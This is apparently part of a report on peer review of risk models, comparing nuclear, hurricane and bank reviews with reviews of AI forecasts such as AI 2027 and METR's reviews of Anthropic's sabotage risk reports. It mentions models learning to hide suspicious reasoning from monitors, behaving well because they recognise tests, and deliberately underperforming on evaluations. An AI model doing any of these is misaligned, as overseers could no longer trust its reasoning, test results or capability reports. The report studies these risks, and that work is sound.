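In Florida, the team spent four days on a commercial model in April 2025 and three days on the state university's model in May, according to the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Professional Team Report* (April 2025) and *Professional Team Report* (May 2025). With one reviewer from each of the five disciplines, each review took 15 to 20 person-days on site. Preparation, the Commission's meetings and the builders' own time would add to this.

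These costs are small compared with what is at stake in a reactor accident or in a state's insurance rates. They are harder to justify for a small research group whose whole risk model cost $100,000, especially because some costs are no lower for a smaller model. A panel covering five disciplines needs at least one person who understands each, however short the calculation.

### Reviewing during the work or at the end

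The main review of NUREG-1150, the NRC's successor to the Reactor Safety Study, came late. A panel had reviewed the first draft of the study, which assessed severe accidents at five plants, and in June 1989 the NRC set up a committee of nine unpaid members to examine the second. *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees* (Taylor, 1990) delivered the committee's report to the NRC's commissioners in August 1990, fourteen months after the committee was set up.

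Both this committee and a separate one from the American Nuclear Society recommended publishing the study as soon as possible. NRC staff expected to need about ten weeks to account for recent changes at one plant, rewrite the chapters that put the results in perspective and add technical detail to an appendix. The short revision may mean that the second draft was already good, since one review had improved it. But a committee that starts its review after the calculations are finished also has a strong reason to recommend changes that fit the schedule.

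In the nuclear industry, fixing review findings costs about a tenth as much as building the PRA, so few reviews can have led to a complete rebuild. The same two explanations are possible here. Serious design faults may be rare, or reviewers may hesitate to demand a rebuild after the utility has spent several million dollars.

A panel that reviews the work as it proceeds can question the design before anyone does the calculations. In the water company's risk model, a reviewer at the first meeting could have asked whether all the attackers were equally skilled. The specialists would then have estimated the probabilities for skilled crews from the start. If a reviewer asks this after the report is finished, each specialist has to make new estimates.

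Early review takes more of reviewers' time, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely it is to find a costly fault. Suppose a design fault costs $50,000 to repair at the start and $1 million at the end, and keeping a panel throughout adds $200,000. Catching such a fault early saves $950,000, so the panel pays for itself if its chance of doing so is above about 21%. The required chance is lower if a late review might miss the fault.

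The main danger of early review is that the panel loses its independence. Members who approved the structure in the first year may find it hard to reject in the third, because that would mean admitting their own mistake. SSHAC tries to limit this by keeping the panel out of the study team's decisions and having it comment in writing, but panel members still spend years with the team.

A reasonable compromise would be a small panel from the start and one or two new reviewers at the end. The panel could deal with the model's structure while changes are still easy to make, and the new reviewers would have no earlier approval to defend. Comparing existing procedures can't fairly test this, because they also differ in subject, staffing and powers.

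### When review becomes compliance

A detailed standard can lead reviewers to check whether a model meets each requirement without asking whether its answer is right. The NEI draft shows how this can happen. In one version, the main benefit of a review was its recommendations for improvement, not the assessment against the standard. A later edit added the assessment as a main benefit and listed it first.

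NRC staff bluntly criticized how utilities used the procedure. In one comment, staff praised the draft's description of the self-assessment but added that in the few examples they had seen, the utility had simply graded itself. Another comment addressed the hope, expressed in the draft, that reviews would become more consistent. The commenter wrote that if this was still only a hope after almost twenty years, the industry was "perhaps doing something fundamentally wrong".

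Time pressure makes the problem worse. Suppose a PRA must meet 300 requirements. Five to eight reviewers working eight hours a day for five days have 200 to 320 person-hours on site, or 40 to 64 minutes for each requirement. That time also has to cover presentations, walks around the plant and meetings to agree on the grades. This makes it tempting to accept a document that appears to meet a requirement without checking further.

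NEI and the NRC also disagreed about how much the reviewers had to cover. The draft described peer review as a sampling process, not an exhaustive check, while NRC staff insisted that reviewers had to examine every requirement. Anderson replied that some of the disputed wording came directly from the ASME/ANS standard, so NEI could not change it. The positions are compatible if reviewers consider every requirement but check only a sample of the calculations behind it. In that case, a good grade doesn't mean someone has checked every calculation.

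The argument for a detailed standard is that it makes reviewers look at parts they might otherwise skip. A reviewer interested in pumps still has to examine human error. Under the NEI draft, reviewers can also ask for any document they think they need, and are expected to use their own experience as well as the list. Without a standard, a utility could choose friendly reviewers and let them decide what counts as good enough.

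US bank regulators have made their guidance explicitly unenforceable. This gives banks less reason to produce needless paperwork, but it also weakens the position of a validator whose manager wants to ignore a fault. A better remedy for box-ticking is to keep the checklist and reserve part of the review for questions that aren't on it. In a two-week review, even one day spent looking for missing accident sequences would make the result less dependent on what the standard covers.

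### Reviewers from the same small community

The NEI draft's experience requirements ensure that reviewers understand PRA, but they also mean that most reviewers have built PRAs themselves and may share the builders' habits and assumptions. The draft automatically excludes only people who worked on the PRA under review. It allows the utility's current contractors to take part, although those who hope for more work from the utility have a reason to soften their criticism.

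The membership of the NUREG-1150 committee shows how small the field was. Its nine members included Norman Rasmussen, who had directed the Reactor Safety Study, and an employee of EPRI, the utilities' research institute. The committee had to judge how well the NRC had responded to the panel that reviewed the first draft, yet one of its members was William Kastenberg, after whom that panel was named. Leo LeSage was also a member while he chaired the American Nuclear Society's separate review. Both committees agreed that the study should be published, but their agreement was therefore not fully independent evidence.

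Florida has similar overlaps. In March 2023 the Commission's meteorologist worked at Florida International University, which was then submitting its own hurricane model for review. The head of Citizens, the state-backed insurer, also sits on the Commission, and the company has a direct interest in insurance rates. Neither fact shows that anyone acted improperly, and a member can stand aside from a decision. The Commission also includes a consumer advocate, who represents policyholders.

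The usual objection to using outside reviewers is that too few are qualified. The NEI draft acknowledges that absolute independence is hard to combine with the necessary expertise. A reviewer with no background in PRA might also spend the week learning basic concepts such as fault trees. The draft makes a useful exception for specialists in earthquakes and other external hazards, who may join after training in PRA even if they have never helped to build one. Three of the nine members of the NUREG-1150 committee came from European organisations, which made it less dependent on the American industry, but it still relied on nuclear engineers.

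The exception for hazard specialists could apply more widely. Most reviewers need to know the method, but one or two could come from a field that uses different methods and take a short course beforehand. They would probably miss many technical faults, but they would be useful for questioning assumptions that the other reviewers had stopped noticing.

### How much a passed review proves

People may trust a model too much after it has passed a review. Suppose that 30% of risk models contain a serious structural error, and that a review catches 30% of such errors, about the same share as the BMJ's reviewers caught in medical papers. If every sound model passes, the chance that a model which passes still has a serious error is:

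0.30 × 0.70 ÷ (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70) ≈ 23%

The review has only reduced the doubt from 30% to 23%. If it caught 80% of these errors, the remaining doubt would be about 8%. Nobody has measured the detection rate of any of the four procedures, so a user can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

A pass can also go out of date. The NEI draft treats peer review as a one-time evaluation unless the utility makes substantial changes to the PRA. It asks reviewers to examine how the utility keeps its PRA up to date, but the utility's staff may not follow even a good maintenance plan. NRC staff commented that there was no reasonable way to update an old review when the standard changed. Florida limits this problem because its reviewers return when modellers submit new versions under revised standards.

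Bank regulators have long acknowledged that validation can't remove all risk. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC warned that even a close match with another model could give a bank "a false degree of comfort". They recommended limiting how a bank uses a model and continuing to monitor it. In the 2026 guidance, regulators repeated that serious risk can remain after rigorous validation.

Users would be less likely to trust a pass too much if reviewers published more than a verdict. The nuclear procedure produces a grade for each requirement, a list of findings and any dissenting opinions. But the full report usually stays confidential, so people outside the utility and the NRC may know only that a review took place.

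## How AI forecasts and AI risk models have been reviewed

AI risk models have no equivalent of the review visits that reactor studies and Florida's hurricane models get. Their builders have arranged reviews case by case, by inviting readers, paying critics who found mistakes, sending scenarios to specialists and showing confidential drafts to an outside evaluator. The best-documented review is of a forecast of when AI will reach a certain ability. The forecast does not calculate any harm, which appears only in a story published with it.

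### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. The main text is a month-by-month story by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and, in one version, kills everyone. The group supported it with five research appendices and a simulation program. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. The group said hundreds of people had reviewed the text, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, though some had seen only parts of it.

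In June 2025, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal reviewed the roughly 300 lines of code behind the timelines forecast, one of the appendices to AI 2027. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) called the model's structure highly questionable and found that the write-up misdescribed parts of the code.

The forecast estimates when there will be a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The simpler of its two methods starts from "time horizons" measured by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. The best AI of early 2025 had a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate.

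Each forecaster chose the horizon at which a superhuman coder would exist. Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half, and Eli Lifland ten years. A Monte Carlo simulation then estimated how long the horizon would take to reach that length.

### Infinitely many doublings in 45 months

The authors gave about 40% probability to exponential growth, in which the horizon doubles at equal intervals. They gave another 40% or so to a faster, "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The write-up contained no equation for this curve, so titotal worked one out. The total time for all the doublings is a geometric series:

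4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

This curve completes infinitely many doublings in the time that ten would take at the original pace. If the curve starts in April 2025, the horizon becomes infinite around January 2029. The formula does not include the starting horizon, so a very weak AI would reach an infinite horizon on the same date as a strong one.

The time needed for n doublings is 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. With 167 working hours to a month, and before any allowance for AI speeding up research, the two curves give these results:

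| Growth from 15 minutes to | Doublings | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinity | No limit | Never | 45 months |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's, yet it adds only about eight months on the superexponential curve. Starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes would add about another eight months. When a Reddit user put 15 nanoseconds into the program, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

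A curve that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation for a while, and titotal accepts that the forecasters could defend theirs this way, since they stop using it once the horizon reaches the threshold. But the curve reaches Lifland's threshold 37 months into the 45, so the date depends mostly on the 45-month limit, which in turn depends on the 10% figure. The limit would be 90 months with 5% and 30 months with 15%. The forecasters did not explain why they chose 10%, and the program used it in every run, so its error range left out uncertainty about one of the most influential parameters.

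The arguments for this kind of curve were weak. One was that companies now release AI models sooner after training them, but this makes progress look faster than it was. If an older model was released seven months after training, a newer one was released one month after training, and the releases were a year apart, the company took 18 months to get from one to the other. Lifland agreed to remove this argument. Another was that going from week-long to year-long tasks might be about half as hard as going from hour-long to week-long ones. That fits the curve, because each jump takes about six doublings and 0.9⁶ is about 0.53, but no measurements supported it.

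METR's data could not settle the matter either. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to its 11 data points, and they matched about equally well. One predicts an infinite horizon by 2030, the other a horizon of a few months.

### Where the program and its description differed

Every curve in the program included the assumption that AI would increasingly speed up AI research, so even the "exponential" case grew faster than exponentially. When titotal ran the speed-up formula backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up was 3–30%.

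The forecasters preferred their second method, which begins with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from METR. The write-up described fitting a curve to past scores to predict when AI would match the best human. The curve gave an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027, but the program never used it. The program used ranges that each forecaster entered by hand, which were September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. Lifland said that the fit had "informed" these ranges.

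The fit depended on an assumed upper limit for scores. The forecasters set it at 2.0, above the 1.5 they took as the best human result. They tested limits from 1.75 to 2.25 and reported that the choice made little difference, but with a limit of 1.4, AI would never reach the target. When titotal let the data determine the limit, it came out near 0.5, close to the latest AI score. Lifland objected that a limit this low makes no sense because existing solutions to the tasks already score 1.0. He is right, but this means the limit came from judgement rather than the data.

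The best-known graph was also misleading. The website showed a rising curve that Alexander called AI 2027's prediction, and he and Kokotajlo compared new AI models with it. Neither method had produced the curve. According to its caption, each doubling gets 15% easier, but the program used 10%. Lifland compared the curve with real runs of the program and agreed that it did not represent them.

The critique contained mistakes too. titotal had claimed that the write-up omitted the hand-entered RE-Bench dates, but later found them in a table, apologised and withdrew the word "falsehood".

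Finding these faults did not require expertise in several disciplines. Anyone who remembers geometric series could have derived the 45-month limit from one sentence in the appendix, and someone found the unused RE-Bench fit only by comparing the text with the code. A person asked to comment on a story about superintelligence has little reason to make either check. The number of reviewers is therefore weak evidence about a model unless the paper also reports what each person examined.

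### The authors' reply

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo on the day the critique appeared. They promised to correct most of the mistakes and unclear passages, and awarded titotal a $500 bounty. They kept their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. At first they also expected their median date to change little, but Lifland later added that the corrections might move it significantly.

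He had already prepared a new version, which let the 10% figure vary and put his median at 2029 or 2030, depending on the method. It still gave a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. Even without superexponential growth, he put the chance above 10%. This is his best defence of the main conclusion, since even a 10% chance of so large a change would be serious. But that estimate comes from the same program, with its other guesses unchanged.

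The two sides also disagreed about method. Lifland thought a forecaster should include every factor that matters, even where data are lacking, and adjust the results by intuition, while titotal thought each addition needed its own justification, because a complicated model with little data can easily produce the answer its builder expects. Lifland acknowledged that the number of freely chosen parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast, and that he had probably tuned some of them unintentionally towards his existing beliefs.

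### Whether a flawed model can still help

Lifland also argued that a poor model is worth publishing if it is the least bad one available. Publishing it lets readers see where an estimate comes from, and criticise the model or build on it. The critique is evidence for this, because nobody could have found the 45-month limit if the estimate had been an unexplained hunch.

Whether the model helps with a decision depends on the decision. To show how many forecasts the data allow, titotal drew six curves and endorsed none of them:

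| Assumed growth | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with research speed-ups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–25 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Slowly accelerating | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levels off | Never | Never |

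Most of these curves would support the same decision by a government considering whether to prepare for superhuman coders before 2032, but they would barely help a student decide whether to start a five-year degree, because that answer depends on which curve is right. The number of curves that agree isn't a probability, since one person drew all six as illustrations and five of them assume that growth continues. titotal objected most strongly to people basing life decisions on such models, and advised making plans that would work under very different timelines.

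### The forecast moves out and back

By January 2026 the group had moved its dates further into the future. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), citing The Guardian, reported that the group now expected fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario.

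The forecast dates then began to move earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that using time horizons to predict this milestone has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. Experts also disagree strongly about whether horizon growth is superexponential, and the answer can greatly change the predicted date. Both problems resemble criticisms titotal had made 14 months earlier. The group added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers.

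The largest change came after METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. METR found that scores on Anthropic's index of AI ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Overall, METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but it thought the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, but called that number very uncertain too.

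Five days later, on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A company with such a system would rather dismiss all its human researchers than use the world's best ones without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast, gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

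They calculate from METR's figures that AI has been progressing 1.7 times as fast as before, which puts it five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Roughly, they start with progress that is 1.9 times as fast, take 80% of the extra 0.9, and add the result, about 0.7, to 1. The ends of METR's range give 1.2 and 2.6, so the forecast could change a lot depending on a loosely measured number.

The update compares several methods, most of which predict a superhuman AI researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement counts for less because several of them use data from the same company. One extrapolates from speed-ups that staff self-reported, and METR regarded Anthropic's informal staff polls as very weak evidence. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the new forecast moves in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a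 little under 50%.

### A sound model and a right forecast

The scenario has superhuman coders arriving in March 2027, so nobody can score that forecast yet. Even if they arrive on time, the superexponential curve will still be unsound, because it would have predicted them by early 2029 for a 2025 AI that could only manage tasks lasting nanoseconds. The complaint from titotal was that the model gave little reason to believe the date, not that the date was wrong.

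After the critique, the group built a new model and documented it more fully. This made the model easier to check, but it still underestimated how fast AI would speed up research. Even the most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's parameters, gave a probability of under 4% that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7 times by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues say that the model was wrong and list possible causes, without reaching strong conclusions about which ones explain the error.

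The group's record therefore gives mixed evidence. The original scenario currently looks closer to events than the longer forecasts that followed it, which favours the group's original judgement. But within about 18 months the group moved its dates later by years and then back again, and it also changed the milestone it was forecasting. An automated coder, a superhuman coder and a superhuman AI researcher are different milestones, so comparing the dates without the definitions will exaggerate some of the shifts and miss others.

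### Carlsmith's six premises

Reviewers had published their verdicts on a numerical AI risk argument four years before *AI 2027*. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, completed *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He split the danger that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070 into six premises. Each has a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

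0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

The first premise is that people will be able to build the relevant kind of AI by 2070 (65%), and the last is that losing power to it would be an existential catastrophe (95%). Open Philanthropy requested and published reviews from outside readers, including academic philosophers, AI safety researchers and Kokotajlo. Most reviewers gave their own probabilities, and their overall estimates ranged from less than one in a million to more than 75%. Carlsmith later raised his own overall estimate to above 10%.

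Disagreements about individual premises can produce such a wide range because the probabilities are multiplied together. Someone who gives each of six premises 90% gets a total of 53%, while someone who gives each 50% gets 1.6%. The probabilities for each premise were therefore more useful than the totals, since they showed where two readers disagreed. Splitting the argument into premises did not lead readers to agree, however. The reviewers had no code to run and no data that could settle the main premises, and a reader could reject a premise without finding any mistake in Carlsmith's reasoning.

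### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI's method for modelling AI-assisted cybercrime, described by Murray and colleagues, has six steps:

1. Describe a scenario, including who attacks whom and how.
2. Split it into quantities, such as the number of attackers, the chance of success at each stage and the loss per attack.
3. Estimate each quantity without help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI ability, such as scores on tests of hacking skill.
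5. Ask experts how a given score would change each quantity.
6. Combine the results in a Monte Carlo simulation to get a range of yearly losses.

This method gives reviewers more to check than the AI 2027 timelines model does. Some of the figures in step 3 can be corrected using crime statistics, and experts have to explain the changes they propose in step 5. Cybersecurity experts reviewed each scenario, and SaferAI's small test with false values suggests that these experts can spot a bad number in their own field. The links between the numbers are harder to review.

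The same test score affects many of the model's estimates, so their errors are linked. Suppose experts conclude from a high score that AI raises the chance of success at each of four stages by 20%. This multiplies the number of successful attacks by 1.2⁴, or about 2.1. If the test resembles real attacks poorly and the true increase is 5% per stage, the right factor is 1.05⁴, or about 1.2. Four separate errors might partly cancel, but errors caused by the same misleading test all go in the same direction.

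The number of attackers and their chance of success are also linked. Suppose 100 skilled criminals each make one attempt a year, and AI draws in another 100 who are novices. One expert correctly puts the number of attackers at 200. Another, asked about success rates, pictures the skilled criminals using AI and answers 30%. The simulation then reports 60 successful attacks. If the novices succeed only 5% of the time, the true figure is:

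100 × 0.30 + 100 × 0.05 = 35

As with the water company's skilled crews, a reviewer who checked each number separately would miss the error.

Defenders' responses create a third link, between the number of attacks and their success rate. Companies that suffer more attacks may buy better protection, some of it using AI, which would lower the success rates estimated in step 3. SaferAI draws each run's values from one expert, but this does not test any of these links. To test them, a reviewer would have to vary the links as well as the values.

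### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

AI companies also assess the risks of their own models, mostly in prose. Anthropic has let METR review several of its risk reports before or after publication. Two cover sabotage, meaning harmful actions that an AI takes on its own and that help cause a later catastrophe. A third covers AI that could automate research.

| Report | Review period | What METR saw | Effect on the text |
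|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, Claude Opus 4 | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | Unredacted drafts, an internal review, written answers, staff interviews | Open issues fell from 17 minor and 6 significant to 9 and 3 |
| Sabotage, Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February to 4 March 2026 | Unredacted report, an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Revisions removed 6 minor issues and 2 significant ones |
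| Automated research, Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 March to 27 April 2026 | A confidential supplement, the questions in a staff survey | METR expected changes that would remove 1 minor issue and 1 significant one |

The clearest correction came about because reviewers could question the developer, and they could not have found the problem from the finished text alone. AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to hide it. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on this written reasoning. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that after reviewers asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR also wanted to check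 the company's answers by questioning staff who had not seen them, but had managed only one such interview by publication.

METR agreed that the risk of sabotage from Opus 4 was low, but thought the model might pursue bad goals without writing anything suspicious. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but disagreed with the report's evidence on two main points. METR thought that Opus 4.6 might have behaved well in tests because it recognised them as tests, and that the report did little to show the upper limit of what the model could do. METR would have been less confident that the risk was very low if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

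The third review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was the harshest. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. METR pointed out that someone who thought the chance was 49% would give the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.

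Five employees at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly said that the model fell short of it. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, but questioning only the people who gave worrying answers can only make the result less worrying.

METR (2026) would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had reported the model automating a key field of research. This is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but it did not exist when Anthropic released the model, and a model that a company uses only internally will never have such a public record.

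In the same review, METR considered Anthropic's assumption that AI would automate AI research before it automated dangerous work in areas such as biology. Anthropic relied on this assumption to use AI research as an early warning for other fields. METR thought the assumption was likely true but did not examine it deeply, because it lacked expertise in weapons and cybersecurity. The conclusion about research in every field depends on this assumption, which spans several disciplines, so a mixed panel would have been well suited to review it.

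Anthropic had the right to veto publication of either 2026 review but did not use it. METR changed only the wording of one minor issue, to protect confidential information. METR was free to say publicly that it was reviewing the reports, so outsiders would at least have noticed if a review had never appeared.

Anthropic's next risk report came out in August 2026. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the trust that helps oversee the company could have requested an outside review but had not. METR later read the public and private versions and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

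METR's 11-week investigation that autumn gave it much more access, including test scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. But Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason to withhold them, but forecasters who changed their dates because of the report had to trust METR's reading of data they could not see.

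## What adequate review of an AI risk model would require and cost

METR's reviews depended on what Anthropic chose to show it. A regular procedure for reviewing AI risk models would need to settle what reviewers test, what they see and who pays them. In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues published proposals from their workshop of 22 people working on AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and AI governance. They aimed to clarify the open questions, not settle them.

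Reviewers have no record of AI catastrophes to test a risk model against, and data on smaller incidents is a poor substitute. Estimates of the damage from known cyberattacks vary widely between sources, and the usual databases of software flaws don't record whether AI was involved. To measure how much AI helps criminals, researchers also need to know how well criminals perform without it, but attacks made without AI may soon be rare.

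### Substitutes for a track record

Sensitivity analysis can at least show which inputs the result depends on. Jackson and colleagues suggest also checking Shapley values, which divide a change in the result among the inputs that caused it. Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers and triples their success rate, so that successful attacks rise from 10 a year to 60. If the analyst changes the number of attackers first, that change adds 10 attacks and the success rate adds 40. In the opposite order, the success rate adds 20 and the number of attackers adds 30. Averaging the two orders attributes 20 of the extra attacks to the number of attackers and 30 to the success rate. If the ranking of the inputs holds when other experts supply the estimates, the risk model is at least internally consistent.

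These tests show which parameters need better evidence, but they can miss structural errors and even give false reassurance. Jackson and colleagues reason that an inaccurate input may matter less if the result barely responds to it, but this is true only if the model's structure is sound. The AI 2027 forecast barely responded to the AI's starting ability because its curve was faulty.

Uplift studies, such as the trials with novice hackers, can check single components of a risk model. Murray and colleagues want to register their predictions before such studies begin, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards. An uplift study would catch a wrong probability for one step of an attack, but not a wrong number of attackers or attempts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) asked nine specialists to estimate the effect of AI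 on one risk model, and their answers varied much more for such quantities than for probabilities. Uplift studies therefore test the estimates that experts disagree about least. Their results also go out of date quickly, because each applies to one AI system.

A register of assumptions would guard against another kind of ageing, in which a parameter that used to be right no longer is. For each parameter, the builders would record what they assumed, on what evidence and how confidently. Certain events would trigger an update, such as the release of a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack. Participants preferred triggers to a fixed timetable alone, which could be too slow in a busy year and wasteful in a quiet one. The register would not cover assumptions that nobody thought to write down, such as the water company team's unnoticed assumption that all the attackers in its model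 were equally skilled.

Building several risk models of the same danger separately would expose some of those unstated choices. Jackson and colleagues add that two models may give different estimates of the total damage but identify the same safeguard as the most helpful, which may be enough to make a decision. They cite weather forecasting, where analysts combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well, but nobody can set such weights for AI catastrophes.

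Separate risk models also share some errors. If testers fail to bring out an AI system's full ability, or the system deliberately underperforms, every risk model that relies on the test scores will understate the danger. Murray and colleagues expect that this uncertainty, if included, would outweigh any other parameter.

As a last safeguard, workshop participants thought that an organisation should not sell services to a developer and later audit it. This separation helps catch errors that the builders have a reason to overlook, such as a convenient reading of a staff survey, but not errors that builders and auditors both make because they had the same education.

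None of these checks covers scenarios that nobody has modelled. SaferAI built nine risk models, while its example categories of attacker, target and method allow 560 combinations. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can help compare safeguards but can't show that an AI system is safe enough to release. Reviewers should ask for the list of rejected scenarios as well as the finished calculations.

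### Choosing reviewers and giving them powers

A risk model of AI-assisted cybercrime needs at least five kinds of reviewer: a specialist in computer attacks, someone who tests AI systems, a criminologist, an economist or insurer who knows the losses, and a statistician. Specialists in a field often don't know how AI is changing it, and Jackson and colleagues advise taking this into account when assembling teams. The points where fields meet in the model are a good guide to whom to include. For example, the criminologist and the security specialist have to be describing the same attackers.

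Reviewers should see a diagram of the risk model before anyone estimates the numbers, because structural choices are hard to reverse. They should also finish their review before the developer releases the AI system. METR's objections to the reports on Claude Opus 4.6 came too late to affect its release.

Outside evaluators of AI systems often get limited access, little information and little time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Reviewers of a risk model also need, among other things, its code and the notes in which experts explained their estimates. The notes are easy to forget, but they may be the only evidence that two experts had different criminals in mind when making their estimates.

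Touzet and colleagues sketch one division of labour, in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. They leave open who the auditors should be. A developer that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one. Assigning auditors at random, which Jackson and colleagues list as a topic for research, would remove that choice even if developers still paid for the audits, for example through a fee to a public body.

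But choosing reviewers at random works badly in a very small field. Three of the people whom Murray and colleagues thank for advice or review also wrote or reviewed the workshop report, which compares the Murray method with a rival one by Jackson and others. Many reviewers drawn from this pool would be colleagues or competitors of the people whose work they were reviewing. Insurers and nuclear analysts could join the pool after a short course on AI.

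Reviewers also need a way to stop developers from ignoring them, as JPMorgan's trading office ignored the demand to automate its spreadsheets. One workable rule would be to mark every finding as fixed, rejected with reasons, or open. For each open finding, the developers would rerun the risk model as if the reviewer were right. If the rerun changed the decision, someone outside the project with the authority to act on the objection would have to decide in writing whether to go ahead. The developers would remain free to disagree about small matters.

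### Secrecy and the supply of reviewers

A detailed risk model of a biological attack could help someone carry one out. Workshop participants therefore favoured tiered disclosure, in which the public learns the general findings and trusted technical bodies see the detailed scenarios and parameters. They thought the structure of a risk model was often more useful to share than its numbers, which are more sensitive and apply to fewer situations.

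One objection to keeping a risk model secret is that fewer people can review it. Outsiders whom nobody had appointed found the faults in the climate-damage study and the AI 2027 forecast. Suppose 1,000 people glance at a published risk model, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing a particular fault, independently of everyone else who reviews it. The probability that at least one of them notices it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. If five approved reviewers study the same model closely, and each has a 20% chance of finding the fault, the probability that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If both groups review the model, the probability is 88%.

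Developers could often let anyone check a model for structural errors by publishing the code with invented numbers in place of the sensitive ones, though only approved reviewers could check the real numbers. The critic titotal found the 45-month limit in the AI 2027 forecast without needing confidential data.

Public review suits cybercrime because SaferAI takes the attack steps in its model from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. It suits biology less well, since the list of steps may be the dangerous part. The public can then contribute little, so the developer should pay for more approved reviewers.

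Developers also have reason to stay silent about a danger before they have a remedy, because disclosing it may bring lawsuits or bad publicity. Participants suggested legal protection for good-faith disclosures. They also wanted a neutral body to collect reports, like NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators.

### The cost of reviewing ten parameters

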